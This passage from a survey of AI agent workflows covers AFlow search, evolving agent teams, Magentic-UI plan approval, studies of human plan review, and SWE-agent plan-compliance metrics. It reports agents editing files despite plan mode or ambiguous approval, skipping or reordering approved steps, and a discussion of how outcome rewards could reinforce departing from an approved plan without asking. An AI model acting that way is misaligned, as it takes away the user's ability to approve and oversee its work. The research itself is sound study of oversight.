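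Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent that chose its own steps. The agent's prompt describes five stages: explore the project, reproduce the error, edit the code, rerun the tests and check unusual cases. Nothing enforces these stages, and the agent can submit whenever it considers the task done. It solved 48.6% of the issues in a single attempt, compared with 60.4% for the pipeline. Most of that gap probably reflects the number of attempts, since the pipeline scored 48.0% when limited to one patch and one test.

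The model kept the skill it had learned at the pipeline's steps. To measure this, Yang and colleagues trained the original base model on the same agent recordings, without the pipeline training. Another model labelled each turn by stage, and they checked whether the code was already correct when the agent first finished editing. Over three runs of the 500 issues, it was correct 605 times for the pipeline-trained model and 484 times for the base model. Later work in the same attempts added 113 successes for the pipeline-trained model and 94 for the base model. The pipeline-trained model also matched the base model's best result after training on about 8 million tokens of agent recordings, while the base model had used 48 times as many.

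These counts measure how well the agent edits and recovers, but a reviewer can't use them to check whether it went through the five stages. The approval of "locate, repair, validate" therefore doesn't apply to the agent.

### AFlow: letting the score choose the steps

In Kimi-Dev, the final score trains a model inside steps that people designed. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, use it to select the steps. They represent a workflow as a Python program that calls language models, and search for a good program as follows:

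1. Set aside a fifth of the tasks for validation. Run a blank workflow on them five times and keep the tasks on which its scores vary most.
2. Pick a workflow to improve, from among the best so far and the blank one.
3. Give its code to an optimizer model, along with a log of earlier changes to it and their effects. The optimizer makes one change, such as adding a step, deleting one or rewriting a prompt.
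4. Run the new workflow five times on the validation tasks, and log the change and the score.
5. Return to step 2. Stop after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top scores no longer improve, and return the best workflow.

In step 2, the probability of picking workflow $i$ out of $n$ candidates with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha (s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{\max})}}.$$

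The first term gives every candidate some chance, so the search doesn't settle too early on one of them, and the second favours high scores. The search doesn't change any weights. People still supply part of the structure, because the optimizer can use ready-made operations such as "review and revise", "test" and "ensemble", which combines several answers. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one such search cost about $44.

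AFlow averaged 80.3% on six benchmarks of coding, mathematics and question answering, with GPT-4o mini running the workflows. Asking the same model each question five times and taking the most common answer averaged 76.0%.

The search can reject steps that a person would probably approve. On school mathematics problems, the optimizer added a step that reviewed the answer and could change it without working through the problem again. Accuracy fell, and the final workflow didn't build on that version. But the search can keep a step that does no harm, much like the idle branch in Ought's placebo program.

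### Reading a discovered workflow

For MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, the best workflow that AFlow found amounts to this:

```
drafts = [write_function(problem) for _ in range(3)]
best = pick_most_consistent(drafts)
passed, revised = test_and_revise(best)
if passed:
    return revised
return fix(problem, failed=best, error=revised)
```

A programmer can understand this program in a minute and needs to read it only once for all later tasks of the same kind, whereas Elicit's agent writes a new program for each request. A careful reader can also find two faults in the last line. The prompt for the final repair has a place for an error message, but the program fills it with the code of the last failed revision. The program also returns the repaired function without testing it. The workflow still scored 83.4%, ten points more than the vote among five answers, so the search was under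 little pressure to correct either fault.

Another MBPP workflow from the same search asks a model to write three to five extra tests before testing the solution, but the code in the published listing never runs them. The function that runs the tests receives only the solution and the function's name. The extra tests go into the problem description, which a model sees only after the solution has failed the benchmark's own test. Someone who approved the steps "write more tests, then test the solution" would have approved a check that the code doesn't perform.

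Role names can mislead in a similar way. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, evaluated a system called DyLAN on graduate-level science questions. A team with roles such as "Molecular Chemist" got 53.4% right, and a team of only general assistants got 54.4%.

AFlow's log helps with this problem because each round makes one change and records its effect, so a reviewer can look up how much the score moved when a step was added. With few validation tasks, though, that effect is hard to distinguish from chance. Jwalapuram and colleagues used 32 tasks for most benchmarks. If a workflow solves half of all such tasks, its score on 32 of them has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/32}$, or about 9 percentage points. Comparing two workflows on the same tasks is somewhat more precise, but a difference of a few points is still weak evidence that one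 is better.

A search can also count cost. OneFlow, a variant in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), has a second model criticize each proposal and ranks workflows by $\alpha P - \beta C$, where $P$ is performance and $C$ is cost. Its MBPP workflow cost $0.07 to run on the benchmark, against $0.39 for AFlow's, and scored slightly higher. Smaller workflows are easier to read, but penalizing cost can also remove steps that help people. If a step that explains each patch to a human reviewer costs $c$ and doesn't affect accuracy, it lowers the workflow's score by $\beta c$, so the search favours deleting it. The same step wouldn't change the workflow's score under AFlow. A designer who wants to keep the step has to prevent the optimizer from removing it.

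A narrower search chooses only among fixed workflows, so a person could approve all of them beforehand. In the software-repair experiments in *RA-MoWE* (2026), for example, one baseline learns to choose among twelve fixed versions of Agentless.

### A team redesigned between runs

In *Evolving Agent Teams*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) have a model revise the structure during a single long project. Most of their tasks are GPU kernels, small programs that do heavy calculations on graphics chips. Each kernel is scored by its speed relative to an expert-written one, so 0.5 means half as fast. A supervisor agent reads a team's records, diagnoses what is limiting the team, writes down the diagnosis, and designs the next team's roles, coordination and shared notes. This is close to Ought's loop of finding the faulty step and changing it, except that a model does the developer's job.

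The supervisor doesn't always follow the score. On one kernel, the first version was a single agent that kept abandoning a fast but difficult type of chip instruction for simpler code. The supervisor added a "Disciplinarian", an agent that blocked any change that didn't use those instructions. The score fell from 0.15 to 0.065, which AFlow would have logged as a failure, but the team produced its first correct kernel of the intended kind, which made much faster ones possible.

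By the fifth version, three teams in a row had failed to integrate one difficult part of the calculation. The supervisor had given the fifth version the option of creating a second agent to share the work, but the option was never used. For the sixth version, the supervisor restricted one agent to the difficult part and a second to the rest, in separate copies of the code. The score rose from 0.34 to 0.49. The agent on the difficult part failed again, so the whole gain came from the other agent, which no longer had to deal with that part. This is a single transition in a single run, and the sixth version also had an extra agent, so the split may not explain the whole gain.

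Written advice had the same weakness. The fourth team had recommended a way to handle the difficult part, but the next three teams ignored it because it was in that team's report and not in the shared notes. The supervisor then had one agent combine all the findings into one document and required later teams to read it. The recommended approach worked in a standalone test, and the ninth version included it in the kernel.

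With equal token budgets, the evolving team scored about 0.74 and Claude Code working alone scored 0.51, taking the better of two runs for each. There is weaker evidence that revising the team helps, rather than just having one. Cao and colleagues give a fixed four-role team's score as 55% of the expert kernel's speed in one place and 31% in another. That team ran only once, apparently on a different version of the model.

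The supervisor tried more than 100 team configurations for this kernel. It recorded its reasons for each, so a person could follow the changes afterwards, but it diagnoses problems and forms new teams without anyone's approval.

### Comparisons at similar cost

"Equal cost" can mean several things. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. A limit on total tokens would therefore mostly penalize a team for giving several agents the same prompt, so the study limits the tokens written by the whole system. According to the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) had matched average reasoning tokens, although single agents took 7.2 turns and centrally coordinated teams took 27.7.

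Jwalapuram and colleagues report accuracy and total dollars, including the cost of searching. Besides SWE-bench Lite, they used a task of their own in which a model has to find several investors' trades in long price tables and work out who could reach a profit target first. They also wrote a pipeline for it. One agent parses the question, others look up prices and calculate, and a Python program assigns the work and picks the winner. These are the results with GPT-5:

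| Method | SWE-bench Lite | Cost | Investor task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.9% | $15 | 48.5% | $147 |
| Vote among five answers | 57.1% | $286 | 57.0% | $478 |
| AFlow | 39.1% | $998 | 56.9% | $901 |
| Trained orchestrator | 41.8% | $84 | 63.0% | $910 |
| Expert-written pipeline | not tested | – | 96.5% | $555 |

The hand-written pipeline won easily and cost about as much to run as voting. The test suits it unusually well, because the same researchers designed the task around separable steps and then wrote a pipeline with those steps. The result shows how much a well-fitting structure can add when the designer knows what the task requires.

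AFlow did worse on software repair than generating a single answer. Spreading the search over many more tasks would lower its cost per task but wouldn't improve accuracy. Jwalapuram and colleagues inspected 14 AFlow workflows. Seven just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, and four of those seven did worse than ordinary voting. The orchestrator trained with reinforcement learning to assign work to four types of subagent used only two of them in nearly every case.

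Search looks better with small models and tasks that a program can score with little computation. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, OneFlow's workflows matched or beat voting on all six benchmarks with GPT-4o mini and cost less to run, not counting the cost of the search. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) ran AFlow on 26 kinds of puzzle. On one kind, workflows of small models averaged 89%, while the stronger GPT-5.4 got 10%. However, GPT-5.4 had only one try, so the comparison was not at equal cost.

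A single agent is usually the better choice when the task fits comfortably in its context. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same number of thinking tokens. The single agent did at least as well unless something impaired its use of the context. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) found that, with equal compute, model-written workflows scored 40.5% against a single agent's 48.0% on one set of questions about long documents, and 33.0% against 38.0% on another. The workflows gained about 39 points on a set that was deliberately made harder. The paper argues that workflows are worthwhile only on tasks a single agent can't already solve. The harder set is evidence that such tasks exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

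A workflow that loses to a single agent may still have useful steps. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, one agent worked through AFlow's steps in a single conversation. It roughly matched the separate agents on most benchmarks, although it scored 3.7 points lower on one, and it usually cost less. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the steps, which a designer can keep without using several agents.

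### Whether the advantage shrinks as models improve

In software repair, stronger models have probably reduced the need for fixed pipelines. *Kimi-Dev* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 50.8% in an Agentless-style pipeline with 40 patches and 40 tests, and at 49.0% as a free agent with one attempt. In the same agent framework, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 62.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 72.7%, all by mid-2025. A 2025 survey also found the highest scores among free agents, but cautioned that these used the strongest models, so the agent design may not be the cause. It recommends pipelines for tight budgets and weaker models, where fixed steps make up for poor planning. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) cites evidence that teams of agents similarly add little, and sometimes do harm, once a single agent is strong.

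On the investor task, by contrast, the expert pipeline improved on voting by 0.5 points with GPT-4o, 10 with GPT-OSS-120B and 39.5 with GPT-5. GPT-4o kept making lookup and calculation errors that no arrangement of the steps could fix. If six steps must all succeed and their errors are independent, the result is correct 26% of the time when each step is 80% reliable and 94% of the time when each is 99% reliable.

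These results fit together if the advantage of hand-written steps grows and then shrinks as models improve. The steps help most when a model can do each one but still loses track of the whole task. GPT-5 seems to have been at that stage on the investor task in its 2025 form, and current models may no longer be. None of these studies compares a pipeline with a current free agent on software repair at equal cost, so we can only guess how far the advantage has shrunk there. If it disappears, a search that selects only on score will no longer favor the pipeline, and a designer who still wants a test run on every patch will have to require it.

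## Magentic-UI and plan modes: people approving a plan before it runs

AFlow settles on one workflow for a whole class of tasks. A system can instead write a new plan for each task and ask the user to approve it. Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, works this way. Its orchestrator directs other agents that browse the web, write and run code, or handle files. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe it, a task goes through four stages:

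1. Clarify. If the orchestrator judges the request unclear, it asks the user a question.
2. Plan. The orchestrator writes a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. For a spreadsheet of recent papers, the browsing agent might find the papers and the coding agent write the file.
3. Revise. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan. Execution starts only when the user presses "Accept" or types "accept".
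4. Execute. At each round, the orchestrator checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If it decides that the plan needs to change, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve that too.

Some actions need approval even after the user has accepted the plan. The developers label each type of action in advance, so uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed.

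Mozannar and colleagues chose plans in ordinary language because users can read and edit them easily. They note that a Python program would allow more flexible plans but be harder to understand. Elicit chose programs for its research agent, whereas in Magentic-UI a model has to interpret each step.

### Plan modes in other agents

Several coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent studies a project and proposes a plan before changing anything. In Claude Code, a user who approves a plan also chooses how closely to supervise the work that follows. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), one option has the user review every edit. Another switches to "auto mode", in which a classifier helps determine what the agent may do, and the agent can work unattended for a long time.

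The barrier between planning and acting can be weak. The programmer Ronacher (2025) wrote in a December blog post that Claude Code's plan was a plain text file. The agent received repeated reminders that it was in read-only mode, but it still had its tools for writing files. In March 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported a related fault in *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*. The user had meant to update the plan, but the agent took the message as approval and edited files.

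A stricter barrier can also cause trouble. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that originally planned in a restricted state, which it sometimes failed to leave until a person stepped in. In the current design, a separate subagent writes the plan, the user approves it or sends it back, and the main agent carries out the approved plan.

A laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) asks a scientist to approve limits on its experiments instead of a list of steps. The scientist sees the objective, the method, which samples the agent may use and the maximum number of injections into the instrument. After approval, the agent runs experiments without asking again, and software checks every submission against the limits.

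### What an accepted plan leaves open

After the user accepts a plan, the agent usually still decides how to do each step. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Some of the sessions didn't use a plan mode, but they show how much a person can leave to the agent after settling the approach.

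Magentic-UI's plans also tend to be short. In benchmark runs without user approval, the median plan had two steps on three of the four benchmarks. In a separate study, twelve people tried the system, and one of their tasks was to compare an aquarium's daily ticket and annual pass prices. One participant noticed that the agent was getting prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust it. A step such as "find the ticket prices" would allow that website unless the user had thought to rule it out.

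Another gap is that, once the user has approved a plan, Magentic-UI requests approval again only if the orchestrator decides that a new plan is needed. If a browsing agent uses a poor source and the orchestrator marks the step complete, the user gets no new request. More frequent requests have a drawback too, because three participants found it excessive to approve a plan again after requesting the change themselves. Approval also can't guarantee that an agent carries out the listed steps. Researchers have separately measured whether agents do so, using SWE-agent.

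### How well people judge plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people recruited online. An assistant based on GPT-3.5 Turbo planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The researchers chose three tasks for which the assistant's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. They split participants into four groups, which differed in whether people could edit the plans and whether they could check and change each action during execution. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and the researchers rated the final plans from 1 to 5.

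The table compares the two groups that had no control over execution. One group received the assistant's plans as they were, and the other could edit them.

| Task | Trusted the unedited plan | Plan rating: unedited | Plan rating: editing allowed | Success: unedited | Success: editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 89% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment | 79% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
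| TV repair booking | 90% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Alarms | 94% | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Flights | 87% | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | 81% | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the correct plans 87% of the time, so their trust barely depended on the plan's quality. The currency task is the clearest case of people accepting a plausible but wrong plan. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. The participants' tutorial had explained this rule, but the step makes sense in ordinary English, so a reviewer had to think about how the assistant would carry out the plan to find the fault.

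The credit card task is weaker evidence of bad judgement. He et al. count trust in that plan as a mistake because the plan was flawed, but the assistant still completed the task 78% of the time.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits made the correct plans worse on average, and the success rate on the alarm task fell significantly. They used the button to delete a step 394 times and the button to split a step, which the currency plan needed, 126 times. Average success across all six tasks ranged from 47% to 56% in the four groups, with no significant difference. Planning with the assistant increased mental demand and frustration, and reduced people's confidence in the plans.

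Some errors appeared only during execution. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. When people couldn't edit the plan, letting them check each action raised success from 6% to 23%. Over the whole study, the assistant failed in 235 of the 717 cases where its plan had the top rating.

The model is now old, the tasks weren't the participants' own, and the bonus for a good plan or a correct result was only £0.05. People may read more carefully when their own money is at stake. A current model would probably make fewer planning errors, but the study gives little reason to expect that people would notice the rest.

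### How often people change plans

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a small study of spreadsheet agents, found that only 10 of its 24 participants changed the first plan the agent proposed, and only 2 edited the plan directly in the interface. But participants responded to 88 of the agent's 99 requests for clarification. Those responses supplied 37% of the new requirements they expressed in plan mode, compared with 7% from their reactions to the plan.

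This difference makes sense, since a question shows the user a decision to make, while a user reading a plan has to notice what is missing. With plan mode, participants still spent fewer turns refining the finished spreadsheet, an average of 1.4 compared with 2.2 without it.

Figures from everyday use are less direct. In March 2026, GitHub began giving companies data on their use of plan mode in its Copilot coding assistant. GitHub's *Copilot metrics now includes plan mode* (2026) mentions adoption and engagement but not how often users edit or reject a plan.

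For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts, while the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. These sessions aren't limited to plan modes, but they suggest that people make many corrections only after seeing some of the work.

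Approval can also become routine. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about the permission requests that coding agents make while working. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code from GitHub's Copilot agent had approval rates that rose by about 9 percentage points over time, though better code could explain some of the increase. People could easily start approving plans just as routinely if one appears before every task, although neither study examined plans.

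### Planning before the agent understands the task

A plan can also fail because it is written too early. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 64 software and research tasks whose instructions omit some of what the user needs. In the main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. An agent that reads the project's records can discover that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

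Each task has five requirements, and full success means meeting all of them. Liu and colleagues gave three models the incomplete instructions and had them work either as usual or in a plan mode, with one phase for writing a plan and another for carrying it out. These are the results for the first submission:

| Model | Requirements met: usual | Requirements met: plan mode | Full success: usual | Full success: plan mode |
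|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 45.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 68.8% | 55.3% | 21.9% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 21.9% |

Full success fell by three tasks for Kimi-K3 and two for DeepSeek, which could be chance. The falls in requirements met are more convincing. DeepSeek averaged 64.8% in three repeated evaluations without plan mode, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so its 55.0% with plan mode is well outside its normal variation. GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 44.7% in its own repeats, so little of its apparent gain remains.

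Liu and colleagues concluded from the records of these attempts that the agents often stopped exploring too early and wrote the plan before they had worked out all the requirements. The plan carried out in the second phase therefore covered only part of the task. An agent working without separate phases can keep changing its approach as it learns more about the project.

Liu and colleagues don't describe a step where a user approves the plan, so the test measures the effect of planning first without human review. A reviewer with the right knowledge might have caught the omissions. But the users in these tasks wouldn't be good reviewers, because their instructions cover at most two of the five requirements. Someone who asked for a retry module would probably approve a plan to build one.

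None of these studies trained a model on final results while holding it to an approved plan, so they can't show whether such training makes a model more likely to depart from the plan. The payment example shows how it could. If the approved plan is to add a simple retry, attempts that follow it fail and attempts that check for an earlier charge succeed, so an outcome reward would reinforce departing from the plan. In this case, the user would also want the change. The agent could return to the user with a revised plan, as Magentic-UI's orchestrator is supposed to do, but the outcome reward gives the same score to an agent that makes the change without asking.

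### Benefits that success rates miss

A benchmark with one correct answer can't measure whether a plan suits a particular user. Seven of the twelve people in Magentic-UI's study edited plans before the agent ran them, usually to add personal preferences. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a laptop charger and knows that only the manufacturer's website officially sells it. A plan to search Amazon might still lead to a charger that works, but the user can redirect the agent before it buys anything.

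Approval also lets a person refuse a task before it has any effects. This matters most for payments, messages and deletions, which are hard to undo. Success rates don't include harm that a user prevented by stopping the agent, and the stopped task may even count as a failure. The benefit depends on the plan mentioning the risky step, which is a good reason for the agent to ask again just before taking it. Participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted this for payments, but several found it unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart.

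There is some evidence that human input also improves results. In a test with simulated users, Magentic-UI's success on a set of general research questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when the simulated user had extra information, including a human-written plan. That user also helped during execution and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so plan review alone doesn't explain the gain. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a team of software agents, comes closer to isolating the effect of plan review. When a person reviewed and refined the plans, the share of tests passed rose from 96.5% to 99.75%. Unlike the participants in He and colleagues' study, the reviewer improved the plans on every measure. Expertise may explain the difference, although *SPOQ* doesn't test that.

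A reviewer can also compare the agent's actions with the accepted plan afterwards. Some open-source projects keep plan files alongside their code for later reference. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls the effect of these files on results the most pressing open question. Even if the files don't improve the code, they can help a reviewer find where the work departed from what the user accepted. But a plan as vague as "fix the payment problem" doesn't help much, because almost any change to the payment code would fit it.

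## SWE-agent: how closely coding agents follow a plan they are given

After a user accepts a plan, the agent still has to follow it. SWE-agent, an open-source program that lets a language model repair software, is convenient for measuring how closely an agent does this because its prompt contains the same plan for every issue. No code enforces the plan. The model picks each action based on everything in its context, and the plan becomes a smaller part of that context as error messages and file contents accumulate.

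The plan has four phases:

1. Navigate (N). Find and read the files relevant to the issue.
2. Reproduce (R). Write new tests that fail because of the bug.
3. Patch (P). Edit the application's code.
4. Validate (V). Run the reproduction tests and write further tests to check the patch.

*From Plan to Action* compares how four models behaved when given this plan and altered versions of it. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a coding model from the French company Mistral. Each attempted the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified under eight settings. One setting used the standard plan and another used no plan. Five altered the plan by omitting reproduction, omitting validation, adding runs of the project's existing tests at the start and end, adding a summary of the changes at the end, or moving patching ahead of reproduction. The last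 setting repeated the standard plan in the context every five steps. The figures below come from an earlier version of the study, which has 16,991 runs. The current version has 21,120.

### Scoring a run against its plan

A program labels each of the agent's actions with a phase. In one run, DeepSeek-R1 opened the faulty file, wrote and ran a test that reproduced the bug, edited the file, wrote and ran a broader test, edited the file again to handle unusual cases, and reran the test. The program labeled the nine steps N, R, R, P, V, V, V, P, V. It gives other labels to actions outside the plan, such as running the project's existing tests.

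Let $\Phi$ be the set of $m$ phases in the plan and $S$ the set of phases that occur in the run. Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that occur at all:

$$\mathrm{PPC} = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}.$$

For order compliance, let $i_k$ be the step at which the $k$-th planned phase first occurs. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence of these numbers, which is the largest number of phases that first occurred in the planned order. A missing phase has no number and adds nothing:

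$$\mathrm{POC} = \frac{\mathrm{LIS}(i_1, \dots, i_m)}{m}.$$

Phase fidelity falls when the run contains kinds of action that the plan doesn't mention:

$$\mathrm{PPF} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|}.$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$\mathrm{PC} = (\mathrm{PPC} \cdot \mathrm{POC} \cdot \mathrm{PPF})^{1/3}.$$

The run above scores 1 on every measure, because returning to an earlier phase carries no penalty. In another run, the agent spent its first four steps on reproduction, started navigating at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. Listed in the plan's order, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three numbers, such as 1, 8, 10, so order compliance is 3/4. The run included all four phases and no others, so the overall score is $(1 \times 0.75 \times 1)^{1/3}$, or about 0.91.

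A third run navigated for three steps, patched at step 4 and submitted the result. Phase compliance is 2/4. Order compliance is also 2/4, because the two phases that occurred were in order but the formula divides by four. Fidelity is 1, so the overall score is $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3}$, or about 0.63. Neither this patch nor the one from the out-of-order run fixed its issue.

Skipping a phase lowers two of the three measures, while adding one kind of action lowers only fidelity, to 4/5, which gives an overall score of about 0.93. The formulas can detect a skipped step, but they don't check whether a step still affects the result, so an agent gets full credit for writing a useless reproduction test.

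*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) uses a language model to judge plan adherence instead. The judge can accept a change of plan if the change was necessary and the agent then followed the new plan, whereas the formulas count any departure as a violation. *From Plan to Action* prefers formulas because it considers model judges costly and potentially unstable.

### Following the standard plan

| Model | Issues solved | Overall compliance: solved issues | Overall compliance: unsolved issues |
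|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Devstral-small went through nearly all the phases in order and lost points mainly on fidelity, which was about 0.8, the score that one extra kind of action per run would produce. It often ran the project's existing tests, which the plan did not include. Running them is good practice, so the low fidelity is partly a fault in the plan. GPT-5 mini also ran them but usually skipped the reproduction phase. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but it often left phases out or did them in the wrong order.

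Three of the models followed the plan slightly more closely on the issues they solved. The difference is statistically significant for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032), but not for DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60).

GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely on the issues it failed to solve, though this could be chance (p = 0.285). The study attributes this to the model adapting to the difficulty of the issue. An easy issue's description often makes the location of the bug clear, so GPT-5 mini goes straight from reading the code to patching it. The scores by difficulty fit this explanation. On easy issues, the model's compliance was 0.75 when it succeeded and 0.81 when it failed. On hard issues, it was 0.83 when it succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

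These comparisons don't show that following the plan causes success. An agent that gets stuck while editing may never reach validation, and its failure then lowers its compliance score. The runs with altered plans are better evidence, because the researchers chose the plan.

### Habit and instruction

With no plan, Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in that order. GPT-5 mini followed a similar sequence but often skipped reproduction. The DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. Devstral-small's high compliance with the standard plan is weak evidence that the plan controls its behavior, since it would have done much the same without one.

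The reordered plan, which put patching the bug before writing the reproduction test, helps show whether agents follow instructions or habit. Devstral-small generally still reproduced the bug first. Its order compliance on solved issues was 0.75, exactly the score for doing the four phases in the old order. DeepSeek-V3, which has no strong habit of reproducing bugs, often followed the new order. It solved 196 issues instead of 191, but the difference disappeared among issues with consistent results.

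For someone who approves a plan, the reordered version is a more relevant test than the standard one, because the agent needs to follow the plan even when it would otherwise have done something else. Devstral-small, the most compliant of the four models, didn't follow the reordered plan. The change may have been reasonable, since testing first helps locate the bug, but the agent made it on its own.

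### Why a missing step can be worse than no plan

Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models, slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small and by a large amount for DeepSeek-R1. But removing just one phase often lowered the success rate more than removing the whole plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small solved notably fewer issues when the plan left out reproduction, and GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation.

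The action labels suggest a reason. Both models reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase. The omission seems to have worked like an instruction to skip that phase, whereas a model with no plan could follow its usual routine. Participants in He and colleagues' study often deleted steps from plans, and deleting the wrong one could make an agent perform worse than it would with no plan.

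DeepSeek-R1 is poor evidence for this finding, although its success rate fell the most. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote malformed tool calls on 349 issues, and the program ended many of those runs after repeated errors. The same thing happened on 413 issues when the plan asked for a summary at the end, which has no bearing on the repair. The model's low scores with these plans may mostly reflect a fragile connection between it and SWE-agent.

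The summary step made little difference to the other three models. Running the existing tests at the start and end also had little effect on GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which did this unprompted. With the extra tests, DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer issues and skipped more of the plan. The researchers think the long test output early in the run led it to set up the test environment instead of finding the bug.

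### Issues solved only without a plan

Each model also solved some issues without a plan but failed them with one: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Much of this was luck. Across three runs with the standard plan, between 20% and 43% of the issues, depending on the model, had inconsistent results. If we count only the issues that a model failed in all three runs, the numbers fall to 4 for GPT-5 mini, 16 for Devstral-small, 4 for DeepSeek-V3 and 7 for DeepSeek-R1. Some of these 31 may still be luck, because a model can fail three times and succeed on a fourth attempt with the same plan.

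The researchers found a common pattern in these cases. With the plan, the model wrote an incorrect reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers suspect that the models had sometimes seen the correct patch in their training data, and that the plan made it harder to recall. If so, a few of the failures caused by the plan would be cases where the agent was trying to work out a fix instead of recalling one. But the models could also have fixed these issues without a test because the fixes were simple, and we can't tell from the runs which explanation is right.

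### Reminders and harder issues

*From Plan to Action* reports that a simple remedy, repeating the standard plan every five steps, raised the success rate of every model. The reminders reduced detours such as exploring unrelated directories, but they didn't reliably improve compliance with the plan. DeepSeek-V3's overall compliance score rose, but DeepSeek-R1's score on unsolved issues was 0.42 with reminders and 0.72 without them. A model can also still skip a step after a reminder, which it couldn't do if program code enforced the plan.

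On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder issues and was designed to overlap less with training data, compliance was 13% lower on average across the plan settings. Agents, particularly those using the DeepSeek models, often alternated between navigating and patching without ever reaching validation. The drop is more striking because the researchers used only the 31 of the benchmark's 266 Python issues that at least one of the four models had solved with the standard plan. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of harder issues from that of less familiar ones.

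Studies of other coding agents also find that compliance varies with the instruction and where it appears. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) examined 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 real projects with context files, which contain standing instructions that an agent loads at the start of a session. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), agents complied almost perfectly with isolated rules, such as where to put a file, but much less with rules that required continuous planning. Over a long conversation, they also kept following rules in a project's files better than rules in the user's messages, so a file may be a better place for an approved plan than a chat message.

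### What the comparison can't explain

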